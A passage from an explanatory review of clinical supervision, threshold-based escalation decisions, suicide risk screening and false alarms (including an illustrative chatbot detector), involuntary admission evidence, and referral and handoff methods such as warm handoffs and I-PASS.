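|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's competence | 0.47 (−0.14 to 1.07) | 0.95 (0.14 to 1.76) | 0.12 (−0.54 to 0.78) |
| Alliance between therapist and patient | 0.52 (−0.24 to 1.27) | 1.12 (0.21 to 2.03) | 0.05 (−0.76 to 0.85) |
| Patient's symptoms | −0.24 (−0.48 to 0.00) | −0.28 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) |

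The first column is hard to interpret because it combines trials that compared supervision with none and trials that compared two very similar kinds of supervision, such as live prompts and delayed video. If both kinds work, only a small difference between them would be expected. Compared with no supervision, the effects on competence and alliance were large and statistically significant, although they rest on only three and four comparisons, respectively. Excluding trials with fewer than three supervision sessions raised the overall effect on competence to 0.74, which was significant.

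The evidence that supervision helps patients is weaker. An effect of −0.24, somewhat under two points on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, would be worthwhile and is larger than the average effect of outcome monitoring. But the interval around it reaches zero, and the effect was not significant even when supervision was compared with no supervision. Improving therapists' skills may also help patients less than one would hope. In a trial with addiction counsellors, supervision improved their competence in motivational interviewing, a method for helping people decide to change, but their patients used about as much of the substance as other counsellors' patients. Schreyer and colleagues cite one meta-analysis that found no relationship between therapists' competence and their patients' outcomes, and a smaller one that found a slight relationship.

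Some trials may have underestimated the benefit. In one, researchers randomized patients instead of therapists, so each therapist discussed some patients in supervision and not others. The patients discussed in supervision did slightly worse than the rest, possibly because therapists applied what they learned to everyone.

Only three of the 32 studies had a low risk of bias, and Schreyer and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for all three outcomes. They had too few trials to test for publication bias, which would tend to exaggerate the effects. They also excluded studies of case managers and lay counsellors, so their results don't cover collaborative care.

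These results do not prove that supervision protects patients, but they are not evidence that it is useless either.

The trials measured average skill, rapport and symptoms over about 13 weeks. Supervisors' most important interventions may be rare ones, such as telling a trainee to send the student for a heart check that day. A trial with a few dozen therapists would hardly ever record one.

### Inadequate and harmful supervision

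An average can also hide harmful supervision. In *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patients in cognitive-behavioral therapy*, Alfonsson, Spännargård and colleagues (2017) thought unwanted effects were probably few but acknowledged that there was little data. The best-known survey suggests they are common. In *Inadequate and Harmful Clinical Supervision*, Ellis, Berger and colleagues (2014) asked 363 supervisees about their supervisors' conduct and classed 93% as currently receiving inadequate supervision and 35% as receiving harmful supervision.

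The 93% figure for inadequate supervision is less alarming than it looks, because a supervisor could count as inadequate for missing a single minimum standard. The 35% figure for harm to supervisees is harder to dismiss, even though it comes from supervisees' own reports and people with a grievance may have been more willing to take part. How often patients suffer as a result is unknown.

Trainees are also unlikely to reveal bad supervision, as with the counsellors who kept quiet about their supervisor's competence. Among the interns Hess and colleagues interviewed, all six in poor supervisory relationships described a supervisor who lacked commitment or competence, for example by forgetting appointments or repeatedly moving them. These interns typically felt they had to look for supervision elsewhere. That may have protected their clients, but it meant that the supervisor formally responsible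 for the cases knew less about them than someone with no formal responsibility.

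## When an escalation is worth its cost

Suppose a trainee tells the supervisor about the anxious student's skipped lunches and thick coat. The supervisor has to decide what to do before anyone can be sure that the student has an eating disorder, and acting on a false suspicion could do some harm. Medicine has a simple rule for decisions like this that balances the harm of acting needlessly against the harm of failing to act.

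### The threshold rule

Let p be the chance that a person needs escalation. Let B be the benefit of escalating someone who needs it, compared with not escalating, and let C be the cost of escalating someone who doesn't. Escalation brings the benefit with probability p and the cost with probability 1 − p, so the average gain is

pB − (1 − p)C.

This is positive when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

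p > C / (B + C).

If B is 50 times as large as C, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A practitioner who follows the rule will therefore escalate even when a person is 97% likely to be fine.

Pauker and Kassirer devised the rule for deciding whether to treat a patient when the diagnosis is uncertain, according to *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018). The rule applies equally to other decisions, and *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* includes referring a patient to a higher level of care among them.

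Only the ratio of B to C matters, and it depends on the step. The table applies the rule to four steps the supervisor might consider for the student, using invented ratios. In each row, p is the chance that the student needs that step, since she may well have an eating disorder but not need a hospital.

| Step | B divided by C | Act if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ask her directly about food and weight | 500 | 0.2% |
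| Send her to a doctor for a physical check | 50 | 2% |
| Refer her to an eating disorders clinic and end the therapy | 10 | 9% |
| Admit her to hospital against her will | 1 | 50% |

Economists have estimated when suicide prevention in American primary care is cost-effective. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, report that safety planning with follow-up telephone calls would be cost-effective if at least 0.8% of the flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. The threshold for cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, was 1.7%.

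Patients' values also change the threshold. If the student dreads losing her therapist so much that C should count double, a threshold of 2% rises to nearly 4%. Seyedsalehi and Fazel add that a clinician might reasonably set a higher threshold for admitting a patient who has plenty of support at home.

The rule needs adjusting when "needing escalation" means that something terrible will happen without it. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that a calculation can then count the terrible outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the benefit. They instead compare the person's risk of the outcome with H/R, where H is the harm the step does to anyone who receives it and R is the proportion by which it reduces the risk. Suppose a step reduces the risk of suicide by a quarter, and its harms are as bad as a 0.1% chance of death. It is worth taking when the risk is above 0.4%. If it doesn't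 reduce the risk, it isn't justified however high the risk is. People who argue about whether a patient is dangerous enough to admit often don't ask whether admission would reduce the risk.

### Why most alarms are false

When few people need help, even an accurate detector will mostly flag people who don't need it. If a chatbot has a million users in a week and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, need human help, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.85 will find 1,380 of them and miss 120. It will also flag 15% of the other 998,500 users, which makes 149,775 false alarms, so only 0.9% of the people it flags will need help.

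These figures are illustrative. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes the test on synthetic conversations that produced the detector's accuracy figures. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites the 0.15%, which is OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of those users may already have help, and others who need it will give no explicit sign.

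About three-quarters of the synthetic conversations involved a risk of harm. At that rate, roughly 95% of the same detector's alarms would be right.

Suppose B is 50C, so the threshold is 2%. Escalating everyone the detector flags would do more harm than good, because the 1,380 benefits of 50C total 69,000C and the false alarms total 149,775C. A specificity of 0.98 would cut the false alarms to 19,970 and raise the share of flagged people who need help to 6.5%, well above the threshold.

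An easier remedy is for the chatbot to ask everyone it flags a direct question about suicide. Suppose 90% of those who need help say yes, and so do 5% of the others. The last column of the table shows the result.

| | Specificity 0.85 | Specificity 0.98 | Specificity 0.85, then a direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in need whom the system escalates | 1,380 | 1,380 | 1,242 |
| People in need whom it misses | 120 | 120 | 258 |
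| Unneeded escalations | 149,775 | 19,970 | 7,489 |
| Share of escalated people who need help | 0.9% | 6.5% | 14% |

Asking the question misses 138 people who needed help, but it removes 95% of the unneeded escalations. On these assumptions, asking is better than doing nothing if a question is less than about a third as burdensome as an unneeded escalation, and the burden is surely far smaller than that. So an easy second step should often come before a more burdensome one. Doctors follow the same logic when they order a test. The threshold model in *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* has two cut-offs. The doctor does nothing below the lower one, treats without further tests above the upper one, and investigates in between.

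People are also less likely to talk about suicidal thoughts when nobody asks them directly, according to the review *Association Between Suicide-Related Outcomes and Primary Care Outpatient Visits*. Asking can therefore bring out information that the conversation had not included. It works less well if the people who say no are the ones in most danger, and it would soon stop working if every yes led to police being sent to the person's home.

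### What unneeded escalation costs

Suicide screening produces mostly false alarms too. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) revisits Alex Pokorny's 1983 study, which followed patients over time and found that 96.3% of high-risk predictions were wrong. Later studies have found much the same. *The assessment of clinical risk in mental health services* (Appleby, Kapur and colleagues, 2018) cites a review in which five of every 100 people rated at high risk later died by suicide.

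Many of the other 95 were probably suicidal and needed help, and treatment may have kept some of them alive. These figures measure how often the scales wrongly predict death, so the share of people who received more help than they needed must be smaller.

Screening for depression has a better yield because depression is far more common. If one patient in ten is depressed and a questionnaire has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, about 39% of the patients it flags are depressed. The other flagged patients usually lose little more than the time a doctor takes to ask further questions.

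A false alarm about suicide can have worse consequences. *Suicide risk assessment*, a 2026 paper on the unpredictability of suicidal behaviour, warns that a patient labelled high-risk may have to wait for trauma treatment, lose some freedom of movement or be shut out of parts of the mental health system. The most drastic consequence is involuntary admission to hospital.

Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, studied involuntary admission in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. A worried relative can call a public hotline. If an official approves the request, the police take the person to an emergency department, where a physician decides whether to admit them. The physician alone can keep someone in hospital for up to five days.

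Emanuel and colleagues relied on the fact that the next available physician takes each case, so chance largely determines whether a person sees a strict or a lenient one. Directly comparing people who were admitted with those sent home would be misleading, because physicians admit the people who seem most ill. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that the strictest physicians admitted 93% of the people they saw and the most lenient 64%. About 43% of cases were judgement calls, meaning that some physicians would have admitted the person and others would not.

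In those cases, admission raised the chance of death by suicide or overdose over the next three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%, and the chance of a charge for a violent crime by 2.6 points, from a base of 3.3%. Admission also reduced people's earnings and led more of them to use a homeless shelter after at least a year without using one. It did not noticeably improve their use of medication or outpatient care. More than half of the people whom physicians evaluated had held a job in the previous year, and people can easily lose a job after a few days' unexplained absence.

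In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, deBoer doubts two assumptions the method depends on: that patients reach physicians at random, and that physicians affect later outcomes only through the decision to admit. The first seems reasonable within a single hospital shift. The second is harder to defend, since a physician who admits readily may also differ in how he talks to patients or what he prescribes. The study also covers a single county and has too little data to show which patients admission harmed most.

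Even so, this is much better evidence than a simple comparison, and it suggests that the stricter physicians were admitting people too readily. If their threshold had been right, admission would have done the people closest to it about as much good as harm. The result doesn't apply to people whom every physician would admit. It also leaves out the burden of the police journey and the emergency visit, because the people sent home had been through those as well.

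Other evidence against admission is weaker than it sounds. *Beyond risk* cites a meta-analysis in which the suicide rate in the three months after discharge from psychiatric hospitals was about 100 times the global average. But hospitals admit people because they are in danger, so the rate would be very high even if admission saved many lives. The paper acknowledges that the figure may not mean admission is harmful.

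A study of American veterans tried to adjust for such differences. The review *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* reports that veterans who had attempted suicide within the past day were less likely to try again over the following year if a hospital had admitted them. Admission was not linked to lower risk for those whose attempt was two to seven days old, or who had only thought about suicide. These are associations, and clinicians may have known things about the patients that were not in the records. U.S. Medicine's *no benefit from hospital stay for some suicidal veterans* reports the researchers' estimate that deciding individually whom to admit on this basis might cut suicide attempts by 16% and admissions by 13%. If that is right, hospitals could reduce both kinds of error at once, which changing the threshold cannot do.

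Unneeded referrals also lengthen the queue for everyone else. Peart and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1.7 million people in England were waiting for mental health care in 2025. They also cite a survey of more than 14,000 users of community mental health services, in which 42% said their mental health had got worse while they waited. Some would have got worse anyway, and nobody knows how much shorter the lists would be without over-referral.

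Escalation can make people less willing to disclose, and this harm is the hardest to measure. *Involuntary Hospitalization* (Speaking of Suicide, 2013) argues that therapists must not overreact, because clients need somewhere safe to talk about wanting to die. It says that even a plan for suicide does not justify forced admission unless the therapist believes the client will act on it very soon. This argument rests on clinical experience rather than measurement, but it is plausible, because trainees stop telling a supervisor things when they expect a bad reaction, and patients have far more to lose. Emanuel and colleagues also cite a study in which patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide later, although those patients may have been more ill to begin with.

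If people do stop confiding after an unneeded escalation, the harm goes well beyond the escalation itself. A woman whose therapist once called the police over a passing remark may say nothing the next time she has such thoughts and means them.

### What missed cases cost

A missed case can end in death. Appleby and colleagues (2018) reported on 1,538 people in the UK who died by suicide in a single year, all within 12 months of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, clinicians had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. *Annual Report 2026* (Appleby, Kapur and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 81% for deaths between 2013 and 2023. Nearly half of those who died had been in contact with services in their last week.

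These figures don't by themselves show that clinicians wait too long before they act, because they leave out everyone who received the same rating and lived. Appleby and colleagues (2026) give a suicide rate of 35.5 per 100,000 users of mental health services in England in 2023. To use an invented split, clinicians might rate 95,000 of those 100,000 people as low risk and 5,000 as high risk. If 88% of the deaths occurred in the low-risk group, about 31 of the 95,000 low-risk people would die, or one in 3,000, and about four of the 5,000 high-risk people, or one in 1,200.

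In this example, the clinicians' ratings are informative, since the high-risk group is more than twice as likely to die. Yet 88% of the deaths come from the low-risk group because it is so large. To reach the 31 people in that group who would die, the service would have to lower its threshold and escalate the other 95,000 or so as well, and it would save all 31 only if escalation always worked.

There are other reasons for caution. Clinicians were judging immediate risk, and more than half of the patients died over a week after their last contact, so some of the ratings may have been correct when they were made. Clinicians probably also prevented some deaths among the patients they rated as high risk, which would raise the proportion of low-risk ratings among those who died.

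Even so, Appleby and colleagues (2018) report that clinical raters found risk assessment and management unsatisfactory in 36% of cases. A lower threshold would not correct a mistake such as failing to ask about a recent overdose.

A comparison with similar patients who lived is more informative. Del Pozo Banos, Lloyd and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Contacts Prior to Suicide*, matched 1,031 people in Wales who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services to 5,155 patients with the same diagnoses who did not. Of those who died, 98.3% had seen some part of the health service in their last year, and 28.5% had come in after harming themselves. *Contacts with primary and secondary healthcare before suicide*, which uses the same kind of linked Welsh records, reports that self-harm visits were less common among the patients who lived. Those who died had more emergency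 visits and fewer ordinary appointments. Services can act on this pattern because a patient who often visits the emergency department but rarely sees a regular doctor is easy to find in the records.

### Whether to sort patients at all

Nielssen and colleagues argue that services should stop rating patients' risk of suicide and instead work out what adequate care is and try to give it to every patient. National guidance in England also tells clinicians not to use risk scales to decide who gets treatment. But Appleby and colleagues (2018) examined the main risk assessment tool in each of the UK's 85 mental health organisations and found that the result determined the patient's management in 80 of them.

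Seyedsalehi and Fazel think the critics go too far. They argue that a tool should estimate each person's probability instead of assigning a category, and that a low positive predictive value is no objection when the next step is cheap and harmless. A tool can also save work. *The prediction of suicide in severe mental illness* describes OxMIS, a risk calculator for these patients. With a cut-off of 1%, it classed 74% of 16,387 patients as low-risk, and they might not need a longer assessment. However, only 2% of the patients it flagged died by suicide within a year, and 62 of the 139 suicides were in the low-risk group.

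The threshold rule removes much of this disagreement. A safety plan and a telephone call cost so little that nearly every patient of a mental health service might exceed the threshold for them, and the service could offer them to everyone, much as Nielssen and colleagues recommend. The service has to sort patients only when a step is too expensive or too harmful to give to everyone. Wrong estimates also do the most damage in those cases, and Seyedsalehi and Fazel concede that, to their knowledge, nobody has yet tested whether using any suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes.

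### Escalating for self-protection

So far, B and C have been benefits and costs to the patient. In defensive practice, practitioners escalate to protect themselves, so they weigh their own benefits and costs instead. A therapist whose patient dies may face an inquest, a lawsuit and years of guilt. If the therapist sends a patient to hospital needlessly, the patient and the hospital bear most of the cost. Suppose the therapist gives B its full weight but C only a tenth. With B at 50C, the threshold falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the therapist will escalate many cases in which the patient would be better off without it.

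Emanuel and colleagues cite research showing that physicians' fear of liability can lead to overtreatment. They suggest that this fear may have affected decisions in Allegheny County, but they didn't test this. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* likewise describes institutions that use risk assessment mainly to manage their own liability and admit patients who may not clearly benefit.

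Blame probably makes this worse. In *The impact of patient death and suicide on mental health professionals*, a survey of clinicians, 98% rated suicide in specialist mental health care as less than 60% predictable, and 69% thought a zero-suicide policy was unachievable. The paper suggests that such a policy may encourage defensive practice, but it did not measure whether clinicians escalated more.

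Defensive warnings also become less informative when they are sent about almost every patient. In *Managing suicide risk in primary care* (2021), Albert, Gallen and Gaur, then training as general practitioners, responded to a proposal that psychiatrists end their letters by calling the patient's suicide risk significant and asking for vigilance. They wondered what a general practitioner should do if such a letter arrived for almost every patient. The psychiatrist would have a record of the warning, but the general practitioner would still not know which patient to telephone.

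A company that runs a chatbot has similar incentives. Families have sued AI companies over the deaths of users, as Peart and colleagues note, but a user who gets an unneeded hotline message is unlikely to sue. Clinics and companies that investigate only their missed cases will keep lowering the threshold for escalation. To correct this, they would also have to review a sample of unnecessary escalations and ask the people affected what happened to them.

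### When the receiving service is full

The basic rule assumes that the person who needs help will get it. If the eating disorders clinic has one appointment left this month and the student takes it, somebody else goes without. Let D be the loss to that other person. The student's referral is then worthwhile only if

pB − (1 − p)C > D.

Suppose the other person has a chance q of needing the appointment, and would gain or lose as much from it as the student would. Then D is qB − (1 − q)C, and the condition simplifies to p > q. The 2% threshold no longer matters, and the clinic should see whoever is more likely to need the appointment. If the next person in the queue has a 30% chance of needing it, a student with a 10% chance should wait, even though she would be well worth referring if the clinic had open appointments. If seeing her would delay the other person's appointment by only a week,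 D is smaller, and the right threshold lies somewhere between 2% and 30%.

A practitioner usually can't see the queue and so doesn't know q. The receiving service knows who is waiting, which is a good reason for it to make the final choice. To choose well, it needs referrers to say how worried they are and why. A letter in which the referrer defensively describes every patient's risk as significant doesn't help it choose.

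Limited capacity also makes a quick second step much more valuable. Suppose the chatbot with a million users can pass only 5,000 people a week to human helpers. If it picked those 5,000 at random from everyone the detector flagged, about 46 would need help. If it first asked the direct question and picked from those who said yes, about 711 would.

Adding capacity is an alternative, but its benefits depend on the kind of help added. *Psychiatric inpatient bed capacity and suicide mortality in Sweden* describes conflicting evidence on whether psychiatric beds prevent suicide. One Danish and one Swedish study found that suicides rose as hospitals closed beds. Two Finnish studies did not find this, and a study of Hong Kong found no overall link between bed numbers and suicide rates.

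When the clinic is full, the supervisor still has ways to help the student. A family doctor can check her heart and blood within days, a specialist can advise the trainee by telephone, and the trainee can keep seeing her in the meantime. These all require fewer resources than the clinic appointment, and she may need them even if she eventually gets one.

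## Passing a person from one helper to another

A referral helps the student only if she reaches the eating disorders clinic, and many referred patients never reach the service they were referred to. The referring practitioner often doesn't find out. The psychologist may assume that the clinic is treating the student while the clinic is still waiting for her to phone.

### How many people never arrive

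Patel, Schettini and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Referral Loop*, analysed 103,737 attempts to schedule specialist appointments for patients of a large American primary care network. Only 35% ended in a documented visit. Another 26% led to an appointment but no documented visit, and the largest share, 39%, never led to an appointment. Some patients may have seen a specialist without the network recording it, so the true share of completed visits is probably somewhat higher.

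Most of those referrals were not for mental health care, where patients miss even more appointments. *Association between continuity of care and attendance of post-discharge follow-up* puts missed psychiatric appointments at up to 20%, twice the rate in other specialties. Patients miss first appointments more often still. *Engagement in child psychiatry department appointments* reports that 58% of the young people referred to child psychiatry at New England's largest safety-net hospital in 2016 missed their first appointment, and about 40% never came even after rescheduling.

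The patients in most danger cannot be relied on to attend their next appointment. *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents With Suicidal Thoughts* cites research in which 42% of adolescents who had attempted suicide missed their first appointment after leaving hospital, and 25% attended no appointments. *Care Pathways and Initial Engagement in Early Psychosis Intervention Services Among Youths* covers 999 referrals to a Canadian programme for people in the early stages of psychosis. Overall, 23% did not attend their consultation, compared with 33% of those referred from the emergency department or a short-term bridging clinic.

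Attendance figures also depend on which patients researchers can reach. *Characteristics of Patients Who Attended Behavioral Health Services After Primary Care Referral* (Song, Oslin and Wolk, 2021) found that 65% of 1,450 patients in a Pennsylvania health system had attended their first specialist appointment. But staff did not complete a follow-up call with another 1,590 patients, so the true rate could be from 31% to 83%. It is probably below 65%, because the patients staff did not reach were more often short of money. Among the patients they did reach, 61% of those who said they couldn't make ends meet attended, compared with 71% of those who were comfortable.

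Poverty is one reason people drop out between referral and treatment, and the number of steps is another. At two community mental health clinics in Los Angeles County, the usual process began with a fax from the child's primary care clinic. The mental health clinic then tried to contact the parents, asked about insurance and the child's problems, decided whether the child was eligible, and booked a two-hour visit with a therapist, all before treatment could start. Parents often knew nothing about the clinic, some refused the referral because of stigma, and staff had trouble reaching parents by phone. If a process has four steps and 80% of the families who reach each step complete it, only 41% complete all four.

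### Three ways to make a referral

The psychologist could just give the student the clinic's number. The student would then have to phone during opening hours, describe her eating to a stranger, answer questions about eligibility, wait for an appointment and go to it. *Social prescribing for suicide prevention*, an Australian proposal, calls this signposting. A chatbot that displays a helpline number is also signposting. The proposal argues that people at risk of suicide need more help than this because they are often isolated and slow to trust a service.

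In a warm handoff, the psychologist introduces the student to someone at the clinic, in person or by telephone. Children Now (2025), a Californian children's organisation, describes how to do this with a parent by phone. The worker helps the parent prepare questions and offers to join the call. During the call, the worker helps the parent ask the questions and makes sure the parent understands what will happen next, and the two talk it over afterwards. A warm handoff works only if someone at the other end is free, so the National Council for Mental Wellbeing's *Warm Handoffs for In-Person and Virtual Services* (2021) advises clinics that can't guarantee this to set aside blocks of time for handoffs. The Council's second choice is to book the appointment before the patient leaves.

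A tracked referral stays open until the clinic confirms it has seen the student. The psychologist's office sends the referral, checks that the clinic has accepted it and given her a date, and later asks the clinic whether she came. If she didn't, somebody phones her. The Pennsylvania health system has a central office that does much of this. Its staff assess patients by telephone, choose a suitable service and help them book. A week or two after the appointment, they call to ask whether it happened, and offer to rebook or find another provider if it didn't.

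| | Giving a number | Warm handoff | Tracked referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first contacts the clinic | The student | The psychologist and the student together | The psychologist's office |
| What the psychologist knows the next day | Nothing | That the student and the clinic have spoken | Whether the clinic has accepted the referral |
| What happens if she misses her appointment | The psychologist may never hear of it | The psychologist may never hear of it | Somebody phones her and helps her rebook |
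| Main cost | The student's effort | Two professionals free at the same moment | Staff time over several weeks |

A warm handoff gets the student through the first contact but doesn't help if she misses an appointment a month later. Tracking can catch the missed appointment, so it makes sense to use both. But tracking is easy to neglect. Song and colleagues report that the Pennsylvania office skipped follow-up calls when it was short of staff or had too many referrals, which is when patients are most likely to get lost.

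### Whether warm handoffs work

There is little evidence on warm handoffs, considering how popular they are. Taylor and Minkovitz (2021), in *Warm Handoffs for Improving Client Receipt of Services*, screened more than 32,000 titles and abstracts and included five studies. In three of them, more people received the service after a warm handoff. Four of the five studies concerned people with drug or alcohol problems, and only one concerned referral from primary care to mental health clinics.

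A trial at the Los Angeles clinics tested something close to a warm handoff. Researchers randomly assigned three primary care clinics to a new referral process and three to the usual one, and enrolled 342 children. Under the new process, parents watched a five-minute video about the mental health clinic. Staff also booked them a return visit to their familiar primary care clinic, where a coordinator sat with them during a video call with the mental health clinic's case manager. Of these families, 80% completed the eligibility screening, against 64% of the others. In both groups, about a fifth of the families who completed screening did not go on to see a therapist. Six months after enrolment, the children's quality of life did not differ between the groups, though the trial may have been too short to show a difference. Because families got the video, the coordinator and the booked visit together,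 we can't tell which of them raised the screening rate.

Another randomised trial shows more plainly that enrolling more people in a service doesn't necessarily help more of them. *Using "warm handoffs" to link hospitalized smokers with tobacco treatment after discharge* describes the design. Staff in two Kansas hospitals either faxed a smoker's details to a telephone quitline or rang the quitline from the bedside and handed over the phone. The warm handoff took five minutes of staff time, compared with 20 for the fax group's standard session. In the warm handoff group, 99.6% enrolled with the quitline, compared with 59.6% of the fax group. Six months later, tests confirmed that 25% of each group had stopped smoking. All of these patients already wanted to stay off cigarettes, so those who answered the quitline's call after a fax may have been the ones it could help.

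In ordinary primary care, the results conflict. *Warm Handoffs and Attendance at Initial Integrated Behavioral Health Appointments* (Pace, Gergen-Barnett and colleagues) covered 2,690 patients whose doctors had referred them to mental health staff working in the same Boston hospital clinics. Only 40% attended their first appointment, and a warm handoff made no detectable difference (odds ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.18). *Brief introductions to increase engagement with integrated psychology services in primary care* (Tobin, DePascale and colleagues, 2025) reported a large difference among 171 patients. Of those who had a short meeting with a member of the psychology team, 80% went on to complete a visit, compared with 57% of those who did not.

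Neither study was randomised, and they are probably biased in opposite directions. Doctors in Boston may have saved warm handoffs for the patients they thought least likely to come back, which would hide a real benefit. In the study by Tobin and colleagues, patients who were willing to stay and meet a psychologist were probably keener on treatment to begin with. Pace and colleagues also suspect that busy staff often cut the introductions short. Fountaine, Iyar and Lutes (2023) ran a randomised study, *Examining the Utility of a Telehealth Warm Handoff in Integrated Primary Care*, but they showed 560 young adults videos of different kinds of referral and asked what they would do, and many people who intend to go to an appointment don't go.

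Research on referrals to social services is also mixed. The review *Screening and Referral Care Delivery Services and Unmet Health-Related Social Needs* describes a study in which 41% of children connected with an educational service when staff referred them directly, compared with 18% when families had to make contact themselves. In another study, adding on-site help to a list of services barely changed how many people used those services (21% against 17%).

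Warm handoffs seem to work best when they finish a step on the spot, as with the smokers who enrolled from their beds and the parents who did the screening by video. If an introduction is followed by a six-week wait, the person still has to take that step later. This is only an inference from a few studies, but it fits two other findings about waiting. Pace and colleagues found that an appointment within 30 days of the referral made attendance more likely, and a same-day appointment made it more likely still. *Evaluation of a brief intervention* describes a brief treatment for people with personality disorder, most of whom came from a crisis team. Four out of five patients with recorded dates could have their first appointment within a week, and 84% of all those referred attended at least once.

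### What the first helper tells the second

A patient can arrive on time and still be harmed because the new clinician doesn't know something important. Hospitals face this risk at every change of shift. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* points out that the night doctor looks after more patients than the day doctors, has never met most of them and has less supervision. A group led by the paediatrician Amy Starmer developed the I-PASS checklist for these handoffs, and its five letters stand for the elements in the table. The examples come from an invented phone call from the psychologist to a nurse at the eating disorders clinic.

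| Element | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **I**llness severity | How worried the receiver should be | "She's getting worse. It isn't an emergency today, but it could be by next week." |
| **P**atient summary | Who the patient is, what has happened and what the sender has done | "She's a student I've seen seven times for anxiety. She has been skipping meals for months, has lost about nine kilos and fainted last Tuesday. I asked about suicide and she said no." |
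| **A**ction list | Who will do what, and by when | "Her doctor is checking her heart and blood tomorrow. You're phoning her by Thursday with a date. I'm seeing her on Friday." |
| **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do then | "She may say she's too busy. If she doesn't come, ring me that day. If she faints again, she needs the emergency department." |
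| **S**ynthesis by receiver | The receiver repeats the main points and asks questions | "So I phone by Thursday, and I tell you if she doesn't come. Does she know you've told us about the fainting?" |

A referral letter usually lacks the last two elements. It can list diagnoses, but it can't show whether the reader has understood it. An instruction such as "if she doesn't come, ring me that day" gives the nurse a job that nobody would otherwise have.

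The main evidence comes from nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) compared 10,740 admissions before and after the hospitals introduced I-PASS along with training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
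| Harm that an error caused | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Harm that no one could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

That is about one injury prevented for every 70 admissions, and handoffs took no longer, at around two and a half minutes per patient. The study had no control group, so other safety work at the same hospitals might explain some of the improvement. This is less likely because the amount of harm that better communication could not have prevented hardly changed, and because the doctors who classified the incidents did not know whether each had happened before or after the programme. Errors in diagnosis fell while medication errors did not, which is roughly what one would expect if doctors were giving each other a better account of the patient. Three of the nine hospitals had no significant reduction in errors.

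Starmer, Spector and colleagues later extended the programme to 32 hospitals, most of them treating adults (*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, 2023). The share of spoken handoffs that usually or always included all five elements rose from 20% to 66%. Junior doctors reported 47% fewer cases of harm from bad handoffs. This is weaker evidence than the 2014 study because the programme had trained the doctors who reported the harm. Several of the researchers also hold shares in a company that sells I-PASS training, although independent statisticians analysed the data. Among orthopaedic surgeons, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues found better handoff notes 18 months later but no significant change in readmissions (*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, 2022).

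All of this research took place in hospitals, where the sender and receiver are colleagues and the patient is nearby. It is unknown whether I-PASS would prevent harm when a psychologist refers someone to another organisation. One difference is that phone calls to pass on information about the person are harder to arrange between strangers.

SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) is an older and shorter format that health care borrowed from the United States Navy. It suits urgent calls, such as a nurse asking a doctor to come. If the student collapsed, the psychologist could use it to tell an ambulance dispatcher that the student had fainted and was barely awake (situation), that she had eaten very little for months (background), that her heart might be affected (assessment) and that she needed an ambulance now (recommendation). The basic format has no step in which the receiver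 repeats the message. Most studies of SBAR are small before-and-after comparisons, and the evidence that it improves communication is clearer than the evidence that it reduces injuries. SBAR is probably the better choice for a 30-second call, and I-PASS is probably better for handing over a patient's care.

### Handoffs in a crisis

A helpline counsellor who thinks a caller is about to die has to bring in the emergency services while keeping the caller on the line. Typically the counsellor first tries to get the caller's agreement and location. A colleague then phones for an ambulance while the counsellor keeps talking with the caller until the crew arrives. If the caller hangs up and the helpline has no address, the crew may be unable to find them. An emergency dispatcher who finds that a suicidal caller is in no immediate danger can also make a warm transfer to a helpline, staying on the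 call until a counsellor answers. These procedures are sensible, but they rest on professional judgement because trials have not compared them with the alternatives.

The period just after a crisis has received much more study. *Toward mHealth Brief Contact Interventions in Suicide Prevention* cites research in which 47% of fatal repeat attempts happened before the first scheduled follow-up appointment. Many other patients get no prompt follow-up. NCQA's *Follow-Up After Emergency Department Visit for Mental Illness (FUM)* reports that in the United States in 2022, between 33% and 47% of patients, depending on their type of insurance, had a follow-up visit within seven days of an emergency visit for mental illness or self-harm. Between 48% and 63% had one within 30 days. These rates were only slightly better than in 2017.

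Safety planning with telephone follow-up is the best-supported way to cover this gap. Before the patient goes home, a clinician helps write a short plan that lists the patient's warning signs, ways of coping, people and professional services to contact, and steps to put pills or guns out of reach. Staff then phone to check on the patient and review the plan. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* describes a study by Stanley and colleagues of 1,640 emergency patients at Veterans Affairs hospitals. Over six months, patients who received the plan and the calls were about 45% less likely to engage in suicidal behaviour than those who received usual care. They were also about twice as likely to attend at least one outpatient mental health visit.

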